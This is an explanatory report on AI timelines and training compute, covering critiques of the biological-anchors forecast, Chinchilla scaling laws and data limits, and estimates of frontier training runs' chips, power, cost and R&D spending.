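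Holden Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, which had published Cotra's and Carlsmith's work. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. This use is more modest, but later forecasts challenge it too. Alexander notes that the report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast.

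Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky's argument is mixed. No new approach has replaced deep learning, and progress has mostly followed measurable trends, but Yudkowsky was right that the estimate of 2050 was too late.

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong disputes the first half of this, arguing that reasoning models' use of more inference to get better answers is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4. One commenter answered that extra inference had produced about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that it soon costs more than hiring people and its contribution is small compared with the many factors of ten still to come from training. Either way, developers can now substitute some inference for training, so there may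 be no single amount of training compute that a given ability requires.

The same reply objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging helps when several estimates miss the same quantity by random amounts, but not when the estimates are unconnected to that quantity, and the reply takes the nematodes as a sign that some of the anchors are. Alexander had argued that the extremes cancel out, and that the result barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means that the forecast depends almost entirely on Cotra's judgement that feedback after hours or days would be enough.

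Recent models offer some evidence on that judgement. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, in early 2026, was approaching tasks that take a day. However, Cotra's horizon is how long a model runs per training example, which can be much shorter than the tasks it later performs. Pretraining, for example, gives feedback on every token. If models trained largely this way can complete day-long tasks, short-horizon skills carry over to long tasks better than she feared, which makes the lower anchors more plausible. RL on long tasks complicates this comparison, and developers rarely disclose how much of it they do.

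The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. Relying on that assumption is a serious problem for a forecast in the 2050s, but much less so for one around 2030, which requires only a few more years of cheaper chips. Nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast for algorithms came from one paper on image recognition, which turned out to be the more important point. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that Cotra had entered the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline as fixed numbers, so her results could not reflect the uncertainty in those rates.

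Growth rates also determine how much a wrong anchor matters. If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement shifts the projected date by seven and a half years, compared with three years if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

### Inferring the requirement from AI's own progress

Newer forecasts leave biology out. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, estimates the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so capable that the leading developer would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

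The group's original method used time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. The forecasters related the time horizons of existing models to their effective compute, chose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and estimated the effective compute at which the trend would reach it. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can change the estimate a great deal.

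In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group therefore kept time horizons as one of three methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing the part above 1 from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The full model uses the current uplift and its growth rate to fit a curve of coding speed against effective compute, then finds the point on the curve where AI alone can do all kinds of coding work. The third method does something similar with the leading developer's revenue.

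Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon but harder to measure. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated it at about 4 on average. METR's study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If uplift is actually 1.2 and the doubling time is still five months, Kokotajlo's figure rises from 21 months to 33.

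## What do scaling laws say a more capable model will cost in compute and data?

Scaling laws help developers planning a training run estimate what they will gain from extra compute. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many smaller runs, that estimate how accurately a larger model will predict text. It is harder to say how much the model's general ability will improve with that accuracy.

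### The formula, term by term

Most later work builds on a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

**L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ**

L is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants fitted to the measurements.

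E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It can't be zero, because most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. A/Nᵃ is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the error added by limited training data. Their sum is the reducible error.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. For a model with GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives:

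1.82 + 0.06 + 0.13 = 2.01

A loss of 2.01 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13%, compared with 16% at the floor of 1.82. The penalty for limited data is more than twice the penalty for limited model size, which suggests that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it trained on. By the same formula, training a model with 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would have taken the same compute and left a reducible error of 0.175 instead of 0.191.

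### Why the first two laws disagreed

OpenAI had followed the best advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages, and found that each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 5%. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power of 0.27. By their findings, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as much text.

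Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which did best at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, finding a clear minimum in loss at an intermediate size. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the results. Each analysis suggested that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so both should roughly triple when compute grows tenfold.

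To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60%.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by reproducing the older result and correcting one thing at a time:

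| Set-up | Power of compute by which the best model size grows |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, the gentle start of each run | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference, and the final set-up matched Chinchilla's result without lowering the learning rate. (The first value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had corrected that figure for batch size, from 0.88.) Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, which left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These make up a large share of a very small model.

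One of the Chinchilla paper's three analyses contained an error. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the software fitting its formula had stopped too early, so the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two analyses and with the ratio used to train the Chinchilla model.

### What ten times the compute buys

If compute grows tenfold and a developer splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by √10, or about 3.2 times. With the original Chinchilla exponents of 0.339 and 0.285, the size penalty falls by 32% and the data penalty by 28%, so the reducible error falls by about 30%. With the corrected exponents, it falls by 34%. Halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute with the corrected exponents and about 90 times with the original ones. At the recent growth rate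 of fivefold a year, either increase would take between two and three years.

The data requirement follows from the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter:

**training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²**

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |

The best split of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between model size and training data is extrapolated a long way, to a model about 2,500 times larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit their law. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. If 20 tokens per parameter is right at Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.018 in the exponent would change the best ratio of tokens to parameters at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by a factor of about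 1.6. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their results at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

### Is there enough text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts with about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, removes low-quality text, and then allows for training on the rest several times. The run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about a fifth of the 300 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need nearly three times that stock, which is just within the 90% interval.

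Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put growth in the stock of web text at 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. That growth in compute doubles the data requirement each year, so a developer starting at 10²⁷ FLOP would pass 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. In an earlier paper they had given 2024 for high-quality text, but that was before researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections.

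Developers often train on more tokens than the rule of 20 recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, they would use up the stock of text a year earlier, in 2027.

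A developer that runs out of new text can keep enlarging the model, but this does not reduce the part of the model's error that comes from limited data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging the model can bring at most the same gain as about a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off.

Repeating the text more often helps only up to a point, and the 300 trillion already includes some repetition. When Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens, too many repetitions made the models memorise the text, and their predictions on new text got worse. The researchers improved the results by using much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the standard method would need about five times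 as much data to match the two changes combined. They also trained a single small model to imitate eight averaged ones, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

These results come from data sets more than a million times smaller than the stock, so they may not hold at the frontier. The formula also fails when data is scarce. It implies that a shortage of text adds the same penalty at every model size, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty grows with model size. The formula would therefore underestimate the error of a very large model trained on repeated text.

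AI models could write training text, known as synthetic data, in almost any quantity. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. When a third of the data was web text rephrased by an AI model, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than on web text alone. Rephrased text on its own gave no speed-up, and AI-written textbooks on their own did worse than web text. However, the comparison was with unfiltered web pages, so developers may already get some of this gain by filtering. The advantage of synthetic text also tended to shrink as the models grew. Synthetic data has a better record in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

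Villalobos and colleagues estimate that pictures amount to the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video to 1,350 trillion, before any filtering, and conclude that this isn't enough to prevent a shortage of training data. Private messages and closed social media could delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold the data.

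### Mixture-of-experts models need fewer parameters per token, and more tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their parameters for each token, so the formula needs extra terms for sparsity, which is roughly the share of parameters not used for a given token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law with these terms and finds that, for a given amount of compute, greater sparsity lowers the achievable loss. As sparsity increases, the best model has more total parameters but fewer active ones.

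*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, that matched a dense model of 6.1 billion with less than a seventh of the compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that this advantage grows with compute, although its tests stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a frontier training run. Earlier experiments had led researchers to think that the advantage shrank as models grew, but those experiments kept the number of training tokens fixed.

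*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) calculates that, for a fixed total size, loss is lowest when 40% of the parameters are active in a model of 30 billion and 22% in one of 671 billion. These shares seem to contradict the case for very sparse models, but they don't account for the extra compute that activating more parameters takes. Because the last reductions in loss are small and take a lot of compute, the paper recommends a range that extends to lower shares.

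The best number of training tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts, and current models use far more than 20. According to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by the AI company Magic, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 675 per active parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of only about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the estimate for Grok 4. Developers can lower the ratio, but they would give up some of the savings that led them to choose it.

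### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Pretraining takes a shrinking share of the compute. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages, including RL, have begun to match or overtake it. Researchers usually measure RL by the share of problems that the model solves, which can't exceed 100%, so its scaling curve has a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, which we can write as:

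**R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᵏ)**

R is the pass rate after C FLOP of RL, R₀ is the starting rate, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 80% and k = 1. It solves 50% of problems at C_mid, about 75% with ten times as much compute, and 79% with a hundred times as much.

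The ceiling is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs stop well before the curve flattens, and some researchers instead fit a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. The curve and the line both fit the measurements almost perfectly. Both gave reliable predictions in mathematics for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but were less reliable for coding and planning. By comparison, Chinchilla was trained with nearly 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine fixed budgets used to plan it.

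A better base model gains more from RL, so RL does not replace pretraining. Magic trained two models with the same method, one with ten times the pretraining compute of the other, and gave each a short RL stage. The model with less pretraining compute then solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, and the other solved 72%.

A developer can also have the model reason for longer before it answers, without more training. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning per question. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that adds 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to each answer, so 500 billion such answers would use as much extra compute as 10²⁷ FLOP of additional training. Longer reasoning therefore takes less compute for rare, difficult questions, while more training makes sense for abilities that a very large number of users need every day. Each token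 of reasoning also takes more compute in a larger model, which Genewein and colleagues expect to slow the growth of model sizes.

### From lower error to general ability

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Between Magic's two models, the loss on worked mathematics solutions fell by only 9%, while the pass rate more than doubled. One reason is that a long solution fails if any step is wrong. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 98% raises its success rate on a 20-step problem from 36% to 67%. Genewein and colleagues note that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them.

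Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" (2023) tries to calculate the link between loss and ability by imagining a judge who reads a text token by token and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. The reducible error is the average evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token. Chinchilla's is about 0.16 by the corrected formula, so an undecided judge would reach odds of ten to one after about 15 tokens (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.16). The judge would need about 55 tokens for the best model at 10²⁷ FLOP and about 140 for the best model at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

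The argument is that if an expert couldn't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model could do the scientist's job of writing them. The compute needed to train such a model is meant as an upper limit, because a model with a recognisable style could be just as useful.

The limit depends heavily on how good the judge is. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the corrected formula gives a requirement of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP if a human judge needs 100 times as many tokens as an ideal one, and about 10³⁴ FLOP if the human needs only 10 times as many. A tenfold change in this ratio, or in the length of the task, changes the requirement by a factor of about 400,000. The floor E is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03 when the whole reducible error at 10²⁷ FLOP is only about 0.04. Finally, the method assumes that the loss keeps falling along the same curve, and staying on that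 curve would take far more text than people have written.

Scaling could keep lowering the loss without supplying everything that general intelligence needs. The best-known argument that scale is enough is Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Genewein and colleagues add that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would surely amount to superintelligence. They assume that human-level AI already exists, so their argument isn't evidence that scaling will produce it.

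On that point, the paper reports a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe is not enough. A model's parameters are frozen after training, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee would, and models still make poor decisions in interactive environments. But the paper treats the likely remedies, such as continual learning and better memory, as extensions of current methods. It also lists what systems built with the current recipe have already done, including writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translating a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

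Magic takes the opposite view for its own field, believing that pretraining, RL on long tasks and very long contexts are enough to automate AI research. It plans to have its agents learn on the job by keeping their experience in the context, without changing their parameters. If that works, learning after release will take only inference, although attending to a long context adds to the compute. If models have to update their parameters instead, each token they learn from will also need a backward pass, and the total compute used for learning will keep growing for as long as the model is in use.

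## How large are frontier training runs, and what hardware do they occupy?

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of models, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, the previous largest.

### What developers have and have not disclosed

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold per year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Compounded over five years, that is a range of about 1,000-fold to nearly 8,000-fold growth.

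The record has grown more slowly than the trend. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by more than six in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but the record less than doubled. OpenAI's own flagships grew about 3,000-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Growth measured from GPT-3 looks slow partly because GPT-3 was well ahead of most large models of 2020, while Epoch AI fits its trend to models that were among the five largest when they came out. Two estimates, each possibly wrong by a factor of two or more, are also too few to show that the trend has broken.

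The training compute of OpenAI's flagship models has not grown steadily either. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining in 2025 to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, probably because market pressure left OpenAI no time for a bigger one. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the new estimate is consistent with that.

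According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size, so outsiders cannot calculate its training compute from parameter and token counts. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The database has no higher estimate for Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 than for GPT-6 Astra, but this may only be because it has no estimates for those two models.

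The few available figures for Anthropic's models disagree. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Greenblatt inferred this from Anthropic's total compute. The article points out that the figure roughly matches Epoch AI's trend for that date. This doesn't confirm the figure, because a company with enough chips for a run of a given size can still choose a smaller one.

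In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took more than a third of that amount. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion.

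"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, replied in that discussion that Mythos and Fable could still be above the limit. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027. Nesov is an outsider, and had just cut an earlier estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models to about a quarter of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP because of McCandlish's statement. Greenblatt's figure for Mythos relies on similar reasoning, so it could be too high by a similar factor.

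Public estimates also lag behind what developers have already trained. Along with the statement about compute, Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026.

### From FLOP to chips

Analysts estimate undisclosed runs from their hardware, and the same formula, turned round, gives the number of chips that a run of known size occupies. An H100-equivalent peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP each second. Ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time one H100-equivalent completes:

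**1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP**

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore occupies about 160,000 H100-equivalents for three months. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, a run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the start of 2030 and occupy about 32 million H100-equivalents for three months.

Changing the assumptions moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumptions | H100-equivalents for 10²⁷ FLOP |
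|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 160,000 |
| 16-bit numbers instead | 325,000 |
| 30% utilisation instead | 220,000 |
| 50% utilisation instead | 130,000 |
| 60 days instead | 240,000 |
| 180 days instead | 81,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation, 180 days | 65,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 30% utilisation, 60 days | 650,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of ten, although the amount of computation is the same.

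Developers can increase a run's compute without adding chips by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Utilisation is hardest to guess when much of the compute goes to RL. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links to other chips. For RL they assume only 5–20%, and 1–10% in their appendix. If half of the 10²⁷ FLOP went to RL at 10% utilisation and half to pretraining at 40%, the run would need about 400,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days instead of 160,000, and RL would take up four-fifths of the chips' time.

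GPT-6 Astra offers a way to check the method because its training hardware is partly public. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on that many, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each chip peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 2.5 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they would complete 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 54 days, or 109 days with 16-bit numbers. Both are believable lengths for a run. But the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ may have been based on the number of chips, in which case this is not an independent check.

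PC Gamer also reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If OpenAI used all of them for a single 90-day run, with the same type of chip, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the run would use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six to seven times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

### Power and money

The power needed per H100-equivalent depends on the type of chip and on the cooling and other equipment around it. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, uses Amazon's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1.6 kilowatts each.

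Denain and Wu assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 350 million H100-equivalent hours, so it would cost between $530 million and just over $1 billion. The length of the run does not affect this cost, since renting twice as many chips for half as long costs the same. The table below applies the same prices to runs of other sizes, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, a duration of 90 days and 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

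| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 18 MW | $50–105 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 81,000 | 90 MW | $260–530 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 150,000 | 170 MW | $0.5–1 billion |
| On trend for early 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 32 million | 36 GW | $105–210 billion |

Electricity is a small part of the total cost. A run that draws 180 megawatts for 90 days uses about 390 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $30 million at 8 cents each.

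The last row is based on today's chips at today's prices, so it overstates what such a run would require. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. About three more years at that rate would cut the rental cost to between $28 billion and $57 billion. Newer chips should also need less power for the same arithmetic.

A developer that builds its own data centre needs far more money at the start than one that rents. New Carlisle's capital cost of $35 billion comes to $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so at that price the hardware and buildings for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP cost about $8 billion. A 90-day run takes up only about 5% of a five-year working life, and 5% of $8 billion is $400 million, a little below the rental range. Published training costs vary so much partly because some count the whole cluster and others count only the share that one run uses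 up.

Epoch AI's cost estimates spread the price of the hardware over its life and add the cost of energy. *The price of the frontier*, by Dror Poleg, a writer on economics and technology, tracks the most expensive run in that data. By July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, the record was hundreds of millions of dollars (in 2023 prices), up from less than a million a decade earlier. It had grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in March 2023, about doubling each year. Epoch AI's trend for training costs is much steeper, at 3.5 times a year, but the two rates cover different periods. The record may also be missing more expensive runs, because cost estimates exist for only some of the models in the database.

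The 3.5-fold growth in cost is consistent with the fivefold growth in compute. A developer that spends 3.5 times as much for five times the compute gets about 43% more compute per dollar, close to the 49% gain that Epoch AI measures for chips.

### Why the final run understates the need

The costs above exclude synthetic data generation and the experiments and discarded models that come before the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. That estimate covers one company in one year, so Denain and Wu looked for other examples.

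They found two in China. MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for R&D. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes it possible to estimate the training compute of each one. Denain and Wu converted those estimates to dollars with the same arithmetic as above:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

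Neither the utilisation nor the price is public. Denain and Wu therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, using the same pair of values for every model in each round. Because a company pays for compute some months before the resulting model comes out, they compared each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
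|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but could not remove the research behind the models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing services from other companies but not hardware it owns, so its total spending was somewhat higher and the true share of any final runs on rented chips was somewhat lower.

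Companies behind the frontier may spend a larger share on final runs than the leaders do, because they can copy what has worked and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, however, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The answer affects how well the leaders' spending protects them from competitors. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns this could build a similar model for a fraction of the cost.

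These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because jobs fail, researchers stop to find bugs, and chips wait between tests. If research ran at half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. Spending is the better guide to how many chips a developer needs, because chips assigned to research are unavailable for other work even when idle.

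A developer's total R&D fleet can be estimated from the share of its R&D compute that goes to final training runs. Running 160,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days provides about as much compute as running 40,000 for a year. If that is 22.6% of a developer's R&D compute, as at MiniMax, the developer needs about 180,000 H100-equivalents year-round. At OpenAI's 9.6%, it needs about 420,000. These estimates assume one such run a year and no other final runs, and they exclude the chips that serve customers.

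The final training run can shrink while total R&D compute grows. GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $9 billion in 2025 (a projection), up from $5 billion in 2024. The final run may be an even smaller share of the total at Anthropic. At the rental prices above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs at most about $105 million. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI, enough for about 39 such runs. Its spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, including serving customers, reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of this spending at fourfold a year.

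## How is one training run spread over hundreds of thousands of chips?

Memory alone rules out training a frontier model on one chip. In a common set-up, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes during training. Two bytes hold the parameter itself as a 16-bit number, and two hold its gradient, the backward pass's result for that parameter. The other 12 bytes belong to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. It keeps a more precise copy of each parameter (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (8 bytes), which set the size of each adjustment. For a trillion parameters:

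**10¹² parameters × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes**

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 200 of them just to store this. Training needs more memory for activations, the intermediate results that the chips keep from the forward pass for the backward pass.

Finishing a training run on time takes far more chips than holding one copy of the model. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 160,000 H100-equivalents for three months. That is enough chips to hold hundreds of copies of the model, which have to stay synchronized.

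### Dividing the data and the model

The simplest method is data parallelism. Each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch and calculates its own gradients. The copies then average their gradients over the network and all make the same adjustment to their weights.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, however many copies there are. If 200 chips share a trillion-parameter model, each chip receives about 10 billion numbers, or 20 gigabytes, per step. That takes 0.4 seconds at the H100's 50 gigabytes a second between groups.

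A batch of 4 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One copy of the model, on 200 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would need 300 seconds to process it, and 100 copies sharing the batch would need 3 seconds. With 800 copies, on 160,000 chips, the arithmetic takes less than 0.4 seconds, which is shorter than the time needed to exchange gradients. Chips can exchange some gradients while they calculate others, but beyond this point they have to wait for the network.

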